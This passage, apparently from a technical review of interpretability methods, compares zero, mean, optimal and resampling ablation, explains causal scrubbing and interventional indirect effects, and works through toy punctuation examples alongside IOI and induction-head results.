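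Another solution is to count positions from the end. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) studies sums written as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. The three formats differ greatly in length, but the answer always comes right after the final token, so the paper aligns activations by their distance from that token before averaging. It computes the averages on operands not used for evaluation. Counting from the end would also suit the punctuation task. The last word of "why do you want that key" lines up with "the" in "that is why I want the key" when positions are counted from the start, but with "key" when they are counted from the end. The sparse averages move to the opening words of the longest sentences, where they probably do less harm.

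In ordinary text, any token could appear at position 12, so an average activation for that position means little, and a single average over all positions is the natural choice. Li and Janson expect that researchers will need such constants to move from templates to samples of training text. When Li and Janson compute this average, they leave out the earliest positions, whose activations may be idiosyncratic.

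### What the choice of reference distribution removes

Mean ablation removes only an activation's deviation from the mean, A(x) − μ, so it keeps whatever the averaged inputs have in common. If the researcher in the punctuation example averages only over questions, the mean is 14. The ablated model still outputs a question mark for every question, so A seems not to matter, even though nothing else in the model distinguishes questions from statements.

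The same thing can happen less obviously with IOI. A head that signals a repeated name does so on every IOI prompt, so an average over IOI prompts preserves the signal. The three-name sentences that Wang and colleagues averaged over remove it. If a component simply adds up the facts it encodes, the options compare as follows:

| Reference distribution | What the mean keeps | What the ablation removes |
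|---|---|---|
| IOI prompts | A name comes next; some name occurs twice | Which names occur, and where |
| Sentences with three different names | A name comes next | The names, their positions and the repetition |
| Three-name sentences from the same template | A name comes next; the wording of the template | The names, their positions and the repetition |
| General text | Whatever is common in all text | Nearly everything specific to the task, including that a name comes next |

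*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses the option in the third row, averaging over 128 three-name sentences for each IOI template and position. This avoids mixing sentences with different structures, but the replacement depends on the input's template, so it is a partial ablation rather than a total one by Li and Janson's definition.

Li and colleagues argue for taking the mean over general text. If the rest of the model had no access to a component's value, they reason, the most general estimate of that value would be its mean over the training data. They studied GPT-2 small's tendency to continue toxic text with more toxic text, a behaviour with no obvious matched inputs. Using 10,000 samples of web text to stand in for the training data, they searched for connections whose removal would stop the toxic continuations without changing the model's behaviour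 on other text.

With zeros as the replacement, the search cut 12 of 11,611 edges, and the average toxicity of continuations fell from about 0.45 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. With means, it cut 84 edges, and toxicity fell to 0.28. The loss on ordinary text hardly changed in either case. Zeros may need fewer cuts because each one does damage beyond withholding information, but the comparison doesn't establish this because the two searches also weighted the toxic examples differently.

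The right reference distribution depends on the question. The mean over corrupted prompts suits a question about how the model chooses between two names, because it preserves the sentence frame. The mean over general text suits a question about everything a component contributes to the task, but it may be inconsistent with the untouched components, which still carry the information that the sentence is about giving something to someone. Free text usually has no corrupted version to average over, which leaves task inputs or general text. The mean over task inputs may preserve the cue under study, while the mean over general text removes far more than that cue.

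### When the mean is the right constant

There are conditions under which no constant does better than the mean, and Li and Janson state them. The loss must be the squared difference between the ablated and original outputs, and the output must be linear in the component. For a component that is a single number, linearity means

M(x; A ← a) = s(x) · a + b(x).

The slope s(x) and the offset b(x) may vary with the input, but the slope must be statistically independent of A(x). Replacing A(x) with a then changes the output by s(x)(a − A(x)), and the offset cancels. The average loss is

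E[s² (a − A)²] = E[s²] · E[(a − A)²] = E[s²] · ((a − μ)² + Var(A)).

The first step follows from independence, and the second is the usual decomposition of a squared error. Only the term (a − μ)² depends on a, and it is smallest at a = μ. The same argument works for vectors.

In the punctuation example, d is linear in A and the slope is always 2, so the best constant would be the mean, 11, if the loss were the squared error in d. Using the divergence between probabilities as the loss shifts the best constant slightly, to 11.47. The mean's loss of 0.55 is not much worse than the 0.48 at that constant.

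Mean ablation can give much worse results in a nonlinear model. Suppose a component is −1 on half of all inputs and 1 on the other half, and later layers output its square. The output is then 1 on every input. The component's mean is 0, so mean ablation changes the output to 0, which the model never normally produces. This makes the component look important, even though the difference between its two values has no effect on the output. Replacing it with a constant 1 or −1 would leave the output unchanged. Li and Janson point out that models are highly nonlinear in most settings, and that the mean can then be an arbitrarily poor choice.

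Asiaee derives a formula that covers some of the ground in between. For each input x_i, let g_i be the slope of the loss as the component moves away from its original value, and let h_i be the curvature, the rate at which that slope changes. If the loss is approximately quadratic and the curvatures have a positive sum, the best constant is

c* = (Σ h_i A(x_i) − Σ g_i) / Σ h_i.

This is a weighted average with a correction, and inputs where the loss has higher curvature get more weight. If all the slopes are zero and all the curvatures are equal, c* is the plain mean. The slopes are zero whenever the loss compares the ablated model's output with the model's original output, because the original activation already minimizes that loss.

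The formula takes little compute, but it extrapolates from small changes around the original values, and an ablation is often a large change. In the punctuation example, the curvature is the same on questions as on statements, so the formula gives the mean, 11, instead of the true optimum.

### The optimal constant

Li and Janson start from a question: what is the best performance the model could have achieved without the component? Their answer is optimal ablation, which replaces A with

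a* = argmin over a of E[L(M(X; A ← a), M(X))],

the constant with the lowest expected loss over task inputs X. They measure loss against the model's original output and not against the correct answer. With the correct answer as the target, a constant could win by improving on the model, and the experiment might then overlook components that shape the model's real predictions but hurt its score.

There is no general formula for a*, so they find it by gradient descent:

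1. Run the untouched model on task inputs, saving its outputs and the component's mean activation.
2. Set a to the mean.
3. Run the model on a batch of inputs with A overwritten by a, and compute the divergence from the saved outputs.
4. Adjust a slightly in the direction that lowers the divergence, keeping all the model's weights fixed, and repeat from step 3 with a new batch.

For an attention head, the constant is trained in the small space where the head computes, before a matrix maps the head's result to the residual stream. This prevents the constant from pushing the residual stream in a direction the head could never write to.

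When Li and Janson ablate everything outside a circuit, they train all the constants together, because the best value for one component depends on the values of the others. Each component gets one constant for all token positions and all its outgoing edges. Separate constants for each edge would still carry no information about the input, but there would be many more of them, and Li and Janson suspect that they could add to what the model can compute. Each new circuit needs a separate training run, and a full run takes 10,000 batches.

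The proof that no total ablation gives a lower loss is short. Any total ablation writes in some value A′, fixed or random, that is independent of the input X. Let g(a) be the average loss over inputs when the replacement value is a. Because A′ is independent of X, learning that A′ equals a says nothing about which inputs it will meet, so the average loss in that case is just g(a). The overall loss is therefore

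E[g(A′)] ≥ min over a of g(a) = g(a*),

since an average can't be lower than the smallest value that goes into it. The loss gap, which subtracts the untouched model's loss from both sides, obeys the same inequality.

A′ is a single fixed value in zero and mean ablation, and the component's activation on another random input in resampling ablation. In the punctuation example, resampling substitutes 10 in three-quarters of cases, with a loss of 0.96, and 14 in the rest, with a loss of 2.89. The average loss is 1.45, about three times the optimal constant's 0.48.

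All total ablations remove all the information the component carried about the input, so if one of them gives a higher loss than optimal ablation, the excess must come from spoofing. Some spoofing may remain even under a*, since a component may have no neutral setting. The proof doesn't cover paired ablation, whose replacement value depends on the input, and it applies only to the true minimum, which gradient descent may not reach.

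### Beyond a single constant

The method can also answer questions other than whether a component matters. Li and Janson suggest training a few constants instead of one and letting each input use whichever gives it the lowest loss. If the loss is then close to zero, the component in effect sorts inputs into a few classes. In the punctuation example, the constants 10 and 14 would reproduce every output exactly, so A carries a single yes-or-no answer. Using several constants is no longer a total ablation, because the choice of constant depends on the input.

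They also use trained constants to find the layer at which the last token position already holds all the information needed for the prediction. To test a layer, they replace the outputs of all later attention layers at that position with these constants. Information from other tokens can arrive only through attention, so the remaining MLP layers can use only what is already at that position. In GPT-2 XL, the loss fell below 0.01 at around layer 35 of 48. The tuned lens, an earlier method that trains a linear map to predict the model's final state from an intermediate one, did not reach a loss that low even at the last layer.

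### Circuits under optimal ablation

Li and Janson ran the same search for small, low-loss circuits in GPT-2 small with four types of ablation, treating the model as a graph of 32,491 edges. At 1,000 edges, about 3% of the total, the IOI circuit found with optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the one found with paired ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. Optimal ablation also had the lowest loss on the Greater-Than task.

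The proof suggests that optimal ablation should beat mean ablation and resampling, as it did, but doesn't strictly guarantee it here, because the means could vary by position while the trained constants could not. Optimal ablation's lead over paired ablation is more informative, because paired ablation did more damage even though it removes less true information than a constant does. Li and Janson infer that spoofing, such as evidence for the partner's names, accounts for more of the loss under paired ablation than under optimal ablation.

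Because the constants are trained to preserve the model's behaviour, they might make any circuit look good. Li and Janson checked this with random circuits of similar size, with 400 to 500 edges for IOI and 200 to 300 for Greater-Than. To save time, they trained the constants for only 200 batches.

| Baseline | IOI, random circuits | IOI, search result | Greater-Than, random circuits | Greater-Than, search result |
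|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.529 | 0.264 | 1.010 | 0.033 |
| Resampling | 6.527 | 1.779 | 2.109 | 0.056 |
| Paired | 4.264 | 0.191 | 1.785 | 0.021 |
| Optimal (short training) | 2.723 | 0.176 | 0.900 | 0.029 |

Trained constants lower the IOI loss of random circuits to 2.7, while no other baseline gets it below 4.2. But 2.7 is still 15 times the loss of the circuit the search found, so constants alone cannot make arbitrary parts of the model perform the task. On Greater-Than, paired ablation did slightly better than trained constants in this check, presumably because the constants had not finished training.

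Li and Janson also support optimal ablation by comparing the circuits found by search with those that researchers had worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size improve only moderately on the handmade ones, with losses 29% lower on IOI and 42% lower on Greater-Than. Under the other baselines, the search found circuits that were smaller than the handmade ones and had losses 70 to 85% lower. Li and Janson argue that the handmade circuits should be close to the best possible, since people built them from a detailed understanding of the model, and that a baseline under which they do so poorly is probably measuring spoofing. This argument depends on the assumption that the handmade circuits are nearly complete.

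They also concede that an optimised constant may bring out mechanisms that the model does not normally use for the task, particularly when several routes lead to the same answer. For example, a model may have a main route and a spare one, with a component that normally keeps the spare route switched off. If a circuit leaves out the main route, training may find a constant for that component that switches the spare one on. The circuit then scores well even though it relies on a route the model does not normally use. The check with random circuits does not rule this out, because a random selection of edges will rarely contain a complete spare route, while a search for the lowest loss may well find one.

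Li and Janson consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because a model that kept many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. But Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output when the usual heads are ablated, so there is at least some redundancy in IOI, the task on which optimal ablation has its best results.

### Later uses

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has since adopted the method with changes. It trains a constant for each component before the search for a circuit begins. Like Li and Janson, it starts from the component's mean over the task data, and it trains for at most 1,000 steps. But it minimises the ordinary language-modelling loss on the task data rather than the divergence from the model's original output. Training the constants once takes much less compute than retraining them for every circuit. However,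 each constant is optimal only while the rest of the model is intact, and a circuit experiment ablates most of the model at once.

Zhang and colleagues tested optimal ablation more strictly in 2026. They argue that a circuit that explains a model's behaviour should reproduce its mistakes as well as its successes. For several existing circuits, they trained constants to make the circuit's output match the full model's as closely as possible. They then measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. Besides IOI, they used Docstring, a task in which a small four-layer model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The table below shows the results for the handmade circuits. In the paired rows, the partner is a corrupted prompt. For IOI, this is a three-name sentence from the same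 template, and for Docstring, it is a prompt with randomised argument names.

| Task and baseline | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, mean | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| IOI, paired | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| IOI, optimal | 100.0% | 10.0% |
| Docstring, mean | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Docstring, paired | 47.2% | 38.9% |
| Docstring, optimal | 81.6% | 42.5% |

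On Docstring, the optimal constants improved on the means in both columns for this circuit, although for some automatically discovered circuits they reproduced fewer errors than the means did. On IOI, they gave nearly perfect agreement on the prompts the model gets right and the worst agreement on its errors. GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of these prompts wrong, so errors contribute little to the average loss that the constants minimise. The higher error score under paired ablation is not clearly better evidence for the circuit, because there are only two candidate names and a circuit that makes more mistakes will match more of the model's mistakes by chance.

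The errors depended on components that the handmade circuit leaves out. Using mean ablation, Zhang and colleagues restored some omitted heads at particular token positions. On new prompts, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The object in the sentence was part of the cause. For 137 newly reproduced errors, they replaced the information that the restored heads took from the object's position with information from a sentence in which the object was a snack instead of, for example, a bone. The circuit switched to the correct name in 107 of them. The omitted heads thus carry information about the particular sentence that occasionally leads the model to choose the wrong name, and a constant cannot reproduce this effect because it varies between inputs.

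## Replacing an activation with one from another input

Resampling ablation replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a second input, called the donor, which the researcher draws at random from the reference distribution. The component therefore still varies across inputs, as it does in the intact model, whereas replacing its activation with a constant would remove that variation. The donor needs no special relation to the original input, so the researcher doesn't have to write a matching sentence.

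### Drawing donors and averaging

For a component A, an output measure m and a reference distribution R, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take an input x from the dataset and draw a donor x′ from R, independently of x.
2. Run the model on x′ and save A's activation at every token position.
3. Run the model on x, overwrite A at each position with the donor's activation at the matching position, and let the later layers compute as usual.
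4. Compare the output with that of the untouched run on x.
5. Repeat with new inputs and donors, and average.

The average estimates

E[m(M(x; A ← A(X′))) − m(M(x))], with X′ drawn from R.

In the invented punctuation example, where A is 10 on statements and 14 on questions, a donor of the same kind as the input changes nothing. A donor of the other kind flips d from 4 to −4 or from −4 to 4, which gives a loss of 3.86. With three statements for every question, this happens in 37.5% of draws, so the average loss is 1.45.

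The spread of the individual losses determines how many pairs the experiment needs. Here each loss is either 0 or 3.86, with a standard deviation of 1.87, so the average over n independent pairs has a standard error of 1.87/√n. The standard error is about 0.19 with 100 pairs, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 1,400. One donor per input is enough when averaging over a dataset with many inputs, but scoring a single sentence requires many donors for that sentence.

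Keeping the same donors makes comparisons between experiments more precise. In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a study by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, each text has one fixed donor text across all experiments. A difference between two experiments therefore can't come from one of them happening to draw more harmful donors.

In step 3, a donor shorter than x has no activations for x's last positions. The donor could be padded, but the component would then receive activations computed on padding tokens, which ordinary text doesn't contain. The induction-head study uses only 300-token texts, so the problem doesn't arise. With sentences of natural length, a researcher can limit the draw to donors at least as long as x and ignore the extra tokens at the end. Ignoring them is harmless in a model where later tokens can't affect earlier activations, but the last token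 of x may then receive an activation from the middle of the donor's sentence. Counting positions from the end, as with means, avoids this, although the donor's activations then come from slightly different absolute positions. Requiring donors of exactly the same length as x solves both problems, but it narrows the reference distribution and may leave the longest sentences without a donor.

### Donors that share a feature with the input

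Drawing donors from all inputs tests whether a component carries any information relevant to the behaviour, while drawing only from inputs that share some feature with x tests whether it carries any relevant information besides that feature. If the researcher in the punctuation example restricts donors to sentences that end in the same mark as x, A keeps its value on every draw and the loss falls from 1.45 to 0. The unrestricted loss shows that A carries relevant information, and the restricted loss shows that the end mark accounts for all of it. A restricted draw depends on the input, so it is a partial ablation by Li and Janson's definition.

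Restricting donors can also reduce misalignment between inputs. Variengien, who co-wrote the original IOI study, later tested its circuit by resampling. The test replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from a sentence that had the same template but random names, so the wording still lined up.

The dataset limits which features a researcher can hold fixed. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) gives the example of a text with one particular first name at three given positions and a particular surname at three others. There is probably only one such text on the web, so it has no donor. Continuous features have a similar problem. Two inputs rarely share exactly the same value, so a researcher has to accept donors that come close. Correlated features are hard to separate. If every question in the dataset began with "why" and no statement did, matching donors on the first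 word would select the same sentences as matching them on the end mark, and the experiment could not show whether A encodes the first word or the end mark.

### One donor or several

An experiment that resamples several components at once can take all the activations from one donor or use a separate donor for each component. The choice matters when the components' activations are correlated. Suppose later layers add the outputs of two components, and both outputs contain the same random error u, with variance 1. The sum contains 2u, which has variance 4. A shared donor preserves this variance. With separate donors, the two errors are unrelated and their sum has variance 2, so the ablated model may perform better than the intact one. If one output contains u and the other −u, the errors cancel in the intact model and with a shared donor, but separate donors introduce an error with variance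 2.

Drawing a separate donor input for each replaced activation tests a stronger claim than sharing one donor, because it allows every combination of activations that sharing allows and many more. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a case with four unimportant components, two feeding into one later component and two into another. It presents using one, two or four donors as reasonable experiments that test slightly different hypotheses. By default, Redwood Research draws a separate donor for each later component and uses it for all of that component's unimportant inputs.

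There are two reasons not to give every component its own donor input. First, the result would depend on how the researcher divides up the model. An attention layer would get one donor if treated as a single unit but eight if treated as eight heads. Second, Redwood Research wants the inputs to each component to keep some of their usual correlations, though it says it is unsure which of these matter.

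### The case against constants, and the reply

Redwood Research proposes that when researchers say a component doesn't matter, they mean that the behaviour may depend on the component's usual range of values, but not on which value goes with which input. It prefers resampling because resampling tests exactly this claim, by preserving the distribution of activations and breaking their connection with the input. Researchers can't mean that the model makes no use of the activation at all, because replacing the activation with an enormous number would wreck almost any model.

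Three arguments against zero and mean ablation follow from this. The first is that replacing an activation with a constant moves the model off its usual distribution in an arbitrary way. Zero and the mean may both be far from the activations the component produces.

The second problem is that mean ablation can affect measured performance unpredictably. Suppose a model predicts a number, and a component is irrelevant on the data under study, but setting it to its mean value happens to make the predictions larger. Mean ablation then makes the model worse if it tends to guess too high on those data, so the component looks useful, but improves the model if it tends to guess too low, so the component looks harmful.

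Third, replacing an activation with a constant removes variation that the model may depend on. The appendix gives the example of a model trained with dropout that has three modules, M1, M2 and M3. The model normally computes its output from M1 and M2. When dropout sets M2 to zero, the model uses M3 instead and performs almost as well. Suppose M2's mean is also zero. Zero and mean ablation then both activate this fallback, so performance hardly changes and M2 seems irrelevant, even though the intact model relies on it. Resampling gives M2 a value that looks normal but is wrong for the input, so the fallback stays inactive and performance drops.

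The counterargument is that a donor's activation inserts false information, an effect Li and Janson call spoofing. In the three-module example, zero ablation correctly shows that the model can do almost as well without M2. Resampling correctly shows that the intact model uses M2's output. But the size of the drop in performance under resampling mostly reflects how much error a wrong value from M2 causes, so it is a poor measure of how much M2 contributes.

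In the punctuation example, the damage from resampling ablation divides roughly into two parts. Averaging the predicted probability of a question mark over many donors gives 0.75 × 0.018 + 0.25 × 0.982, or 0.26, for every sentence. The optimal constant gives the same output, with a loss of 0.48. But resampling ablation normally averages the losses of the separate runs, which gives 1.45. The additional 0.97 arises because each donor makes the model confident of one mark or the other, and that confidence is often misplaced.

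Avoiding unusual values is a weaker reason to prefer resampling than it seems. In the punctuation example, A never takes its mean value of 11, yet mean ablation worsens performance by only 0.55. A donor's activation is also natural only by itself, because the other components still reflect x. But resampling gives the better answer in the earlier example where a component is −1 or 1 and the output is its square. Every donor supplies −1 or 1, so the output stays at 1 and the component correctly appears irrelevant. The better choice depends on whether the researcher wants to know if the model uses the component's information about the input or how well it could perform without that information.

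### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research developed causal scrubbing, a general method that uses resampling to test explanations of a network. An explanation usually makes claims about many components, such as what each one computes and which connections are irrelevant. Each claim implies that certain activations are interchangeable. Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted exchanges together and measures how much of the network's behaviour remains.

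A hypothesis consists of a graph of the model's computation, a simpler graph whose nodes are understandable features, and a mapping that assigns each feature to a part of the model. Researchers may rewrite the model's graph as long as the new graph computes the same function. For example, they can split an attention head's output into the previous token's contribution and the remainder, then claim that only the previous token's contribution matters.

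Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, the longer write-up, illustrate the method with a model that reads three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A computes whether the first number exceeds 3, B computes whether the second does, and D computes whether at least one of them does. The third number and another component, C, are irrelevant. With (5, 6, 7) as the starting input, one round could go like this:

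1. Start at the output, which depends on D. For (5, 6, 7), D should represent "true", so draw any input for which this also holds, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. To compute D, find values for A, B and C. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) that the first number exceeds 3, such as (9, 2, 1). For B, draw one that agrees that the second number does not, such as (1, 3, 8). For C, draw any input at all.
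3. Repeat this one level further down. A receives the first number, 9, from its own input, but its second and third numbers come from another random input. B receives its second number, 3, from its own input and the others from a random one.
4. Compute A, B and C from these mixed inputs, then D, then the output, and score the output against the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

Each round uses a new starting input, and the average score over many rounds is compared with the intact model's score. If the hypothesis is correct, A still represents "true" and B "false", D is still "true", and the output should hardly change. The swaps must proceed backwards from the output because each draw determines what the next ones must match. The procedure computes a component once for every path from it to the output, so in the worst case the amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

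Redwood Research usually reports the result as a percentage of loss recovered,

(L₀ − L_scrubbed) / (L₀ − L_intact),

where L₀ is a reference loss that marks 0%. By default, L₀ is the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. The percentage can exceed 100 or fall below zero. It also has to be read together with how much the hypothesis claims. A hypothesis on which everything in the model matters permits no swaps, so it always recovers 100% and explains nothing.

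In one application, a small transformer classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The hypothesis is that two heads check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks the nesting. Recovery was 88% after adding a detailed account of how the model carries out the first two checks, and 84% after adding an account of the nesting check instead. With both accounts, it fell to 72%. A single run of the combined test could mix activations from as many as 51 inputs.

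### The induction-head study

The language-model application concerns induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" occurs again, an induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and raises the probability that "ley" comes next. An attention head does this using a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at each position it might attend to. It copies the value from wherever the key matches the query.

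*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* studies a model with two layers, eight attention heads per layer, and no MLPs. Two heads in the second layer act as induction heads. The study measures loss only after tokens for which induction tends to help. Resampling the outputs of both induction heads raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The study treats 0.213 as 0% of the loss recovered and 0.160 as 100%.

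The first hypothesis was the standard account, in which a first-layer head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "ley" records that "urs" came before it. The induction heads form their keys from this information alone, their queries directly from the current token, and their values directly from the token they attend to. The researchers supplied everything else from the donor text, first for one of these three vectors at a time and then for all three. They then allowed the induction heads more information, as the table shows.

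| What the induction heads may use | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the standard account allows | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the nearby tokens as processed by all first-layer heads, with attention patterns from the donor | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the unaltered output of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
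| As in the third row, but with three of those heads treated as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

In every row, the combined score is close to the product of the other three. For the standard account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. Errors in the queries, keys and values compound, so an account that scores fairly well on each can still score badly overall.

The 91% hypothesis recovers the most but specifies little, because it leaves four heads intact. The 86% version is more specific about three of them. These heads often attend to earlier copies of the current token, which in the first layer has the same effect as attending to the token itself. The researchers then restricted the donors for the head that normally attends to the previous token. This head behaves differently around certain quotation marks, articles and full stops, so they took its attention pattern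 from a text where the corresponding position was equally typical or atypical. This brought the total to 89%.

The 35% and 86% scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms. Some of the missing recovery may come from false information in the donor text rather than from mechanisms the hypothesis omits, although the 0% point also includes such damage. In the discussion below *Causal Scrubbing*, one of the researchers wrote a few months later that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret these numbers. They would have taken a score around 95% to mean that an explanation was basically correct. They suggested testing whether an explanation helps with some other task, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail. In a later comment, a member of the team wrote that the low scores were part of why Redwood Research gave up interpretability work.

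### False hypotheses that pass

A false hypothesis can get a high score because causal scrubbing compares averages. Suppose the behaviour to explain in the punctuation example is the average of d, which is −2 in the intact model. Under the false hypothesis that A is irrelevant, any donor is allowed. Resampling A changes the predicted mark on 37.5% of sentences, but d goes from 4 to −4 as often as from −4 to 4, so the average is still −2 and the hypothesis gets a perfect score. Comparing the outputs sentence by sentence would show that the hypothesis is false.

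A scrubbed model can do better than the original. The appendix describes a game in which a model is asked for the last bit of a number's hash, which it cannot compute. A correct guess earns 2 points in easy mode and 10 in hard mode, while a wrong guess loses 1 point in easy mode and 20 in hard mode. Saying "I don't know" scores 0 in either mode. The best strategy is to guess in easy mode, for an average of 0.5 points, and to say "I don't know" in hard mode. The two modes are equally common, so the model averages 0.25 points overall.

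Under the false hypothesis that the model outputs its guess in easy mode and the correct answer in hard mode, causal scrubbing may replace a hard input with any input that would have the same output. Half the time the replacement is another hard input, and the model outputs "I don't know". The other half it is an easy input on which the model happens to guess the answer to the original question, so it scores 10. Hard inputs then average 5 points, while easy inputs drop to 0.25 because half their replacements produce "I don't know". The overall average rises from 0.25 to about 2.6 because the hypothesis uses the correct answers to select replacements.

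Omitting harmful components from a hypothesis can have a similar effect. The IOI circuit includes heads that lower the score of the correct name. Testing a hypothesis that leaves them out means replacing their activations with unrelated ones. This raises the score, which can hide the omission of helpful components.

Comparing the scrubbed and original outputs on each input catches many such errors, but an exact match would require explaining every random quirk of the model, which is partly why Redwood Research prefers average loss. The comparison can also miss cancellation inside the model, according to a reply below the appendix. If three components compute sin(x), sin(x) and −sin(x), an explanation with only one sin(x) component reproduces every output but misses the other two components. Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis and checking whether the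 score changes. Redwood had no general solution for cases where the adversary divides up the model in a way that is incompatible with the original hypothesis.

### Mediators drawn from a distribution

Statisticians also replace mediators with random draws, but for a different reason. Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so estimates of the natural indirect effect depend on assumptions that experiments can't test. The estimates also fail if the treatment affects a third variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. In a study of HIV drugs, for example, the drugs' toxicity might affect both how regularly patients took their pills, which was the mediator, and the success of the treatment.

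Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2012), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, define a direct effect as the effect of changing the treatment while drawing the mediator from a fixed distribution. This definition does not refer to the same patient in two conditions. They liken it to standardising death rates, where statisticians apply the same age distribution to two places before comparing their rates.

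VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins built on this approach in 2014. With x for no treatment and x′ for treatment, let G(x) be a random draw from the mediator values of untreated patients with the same background, and G(x′) a draw from those of treated patients. The interventional indirect effect is

E[Y(x′, G(x′))] − E[Y(x′, G(x))].

Everyone receives the treatment, and only the source of the mediator value changes. Researchers can estimate the effect of this change even when a variable like toxicity interferes, which is why *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* uses it. But direct and indirect effects of this kind add up to a total in which the mediator is also random, and *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) notes that this total generally differs from the ordinary effect of treatment.

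This closely resembles resampling ablation, with inputs corresponding to patients and the component to the mediator. The obstacle is different, because a network can easily be rerun on the same input, but without a matched pair there is no x′ for a given x. Resampling ablation therefore uses activations from other inputs instead.

### An effect that passes through nobody

Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, argues that a measure of mediation should be zero whenever no individual has a mediated effect. The natural indirect effect meets this requirement, but the interventional one doesn't. A limiting case of Miles's counterexample has two equally large groups:

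| Group | Mediator without treatment | Mediator with treatment | Outcome under treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0 | 1 | Always 1 |
| Second half | 1 | 1 | Equal to the mediator |

In the first group, treatment changes the mediator, but the mediator doesn't affect the outcome. In the second, the mediator affects the outcome, but treatment doesn't change the mediator. So treatment doesn't change any patient's outcome through the mediator.

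Mediator values drawn from treated patients are always 1, so everyone's outcome is 1. Values drawn from untreated patients are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average outcome is then still 1 in the first group but 0.5 in the second, which gives 0.75 overall. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. It arises because the random draw gives mediator values from the first group to patients in the second. In Miles's general version, the effect is π(1 − π)(2β − 1), where π is the share of patients in the first group and β is the probability that a treated patient's mediator is 1. This effect can come arbitrarily close to 1/4 or −1/4.

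VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen argued in 2017 that such cases would be extremely unusual because they require that the two groups don't overlap at all. Miles answers that ruling them out takes an additional assumption. Even if some overlap is guaranteed, the interventional effect can still have the wrong sign, coming out negative when every individual's mediated effect is zero or positive. According to *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025), another alternative, the separable indirect effect, has the same problem, and the natural indirect effect remains the standard measure.

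The same thing can happen inside a network. Suppose half the sentences in the punctuation dataset are quoted speech. In quoted sentences, a component B is 1 for questions and 0 for statements, but later layers ignore it. In unquoted sentences, B is always 1, and later layers would make a question mark less likely if it were 0. Changing a statement into a question therefore never affects the output through B. Resampling B still makes the model's predictions worse, because some unquoted questions receive a 0 from quoted statements. A non-zero score therefore shows that B varies across the dataset and that some outputs depend on it, but not that B helps the model choose the punctuation of any actual sentence.

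In this example, the false effect disappears if quoted sentences get quoted donors and unquoted sentences get unquoted donors. This works because changing the mark at the end of a sentence doesn't change whether the sentence is quoted. Miles shows that such matching is not enough in general when the matched feature changes with the treatment. A researcher who can write even a few matched pairs can check more directly by running the network on both members of each pair. If B has a large effect under random donors but none in any of the pairs, the score under random donors may come from mixing different kinds of sentence.

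## Building the counterfactual in activation space

Patching in an activation from a random donor input replaces everything the component carries. If a researcher wants to change only whether a sentence is a question, using a donor question also changes the subject, wording and tone. Writing a matched partner that avoids this may be impossible, but labelling sentences as questions or statements is easy. With enough labels, a researcher can build a latent counterfactual, an activation that represents a changed value of one variable but that no input produced. Four common ways to build one are adding the difference between two class means, swapping part of the activation between two inputs, erasing a concept, and setting a learned feature to a chosen value.

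A new invented version of the punctuation task lets us compare them. Suppose the activation at the last token has two coordinates, (q, s). The first is 1 for questions and 0 for statements, and the second is 1 for quoted speech and 0 otherwise. Half the sentences are questions. Of the questions, 80% are quoted, and of the statements, 20%. Later layers compute

d = 4q + 2s − 3,

so d is −3 for an unquoted statement, −1 for a quoted statement, 1 for an unquoted question and 3 for a quoted question. The right counterfactual for an unquoted statement changes (0, 0) to (1, 0) and raises d by 4. In a real model, the variables don't come with a coordinate each, so the researcher has to find the direction that corresponds to q.

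### Adding the difference between two class means

The simplest construction averages the activations of each class and adds the difference:

δ = μ(questions) − μ(statements), h′ = h + αδ.

Here h is the original activation, and the strength α is 1 for a full change of class. The method needs no training, and the labelled sentences can have any length if they share a comparable position, such as the last token.

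In the example, the average question is (1, 0.8) and the average statement is (0, 0.2), so δ is (1, 0.6). Adding δ to an unquoted statement gives (1, 0.6) and raises d from −3 to 2.2. The measured effect is 5.2, although changing the sentence into a question should add only 4. Quoted speech is more common among the questions, so δ also moves the activation 60% of the way towards quoted speech, which adds the other 1.2. Even if q had no effect on later layers, adding δ would still raise d by 1.2, and the researcher would wrongly attribute that increase to the question variable.

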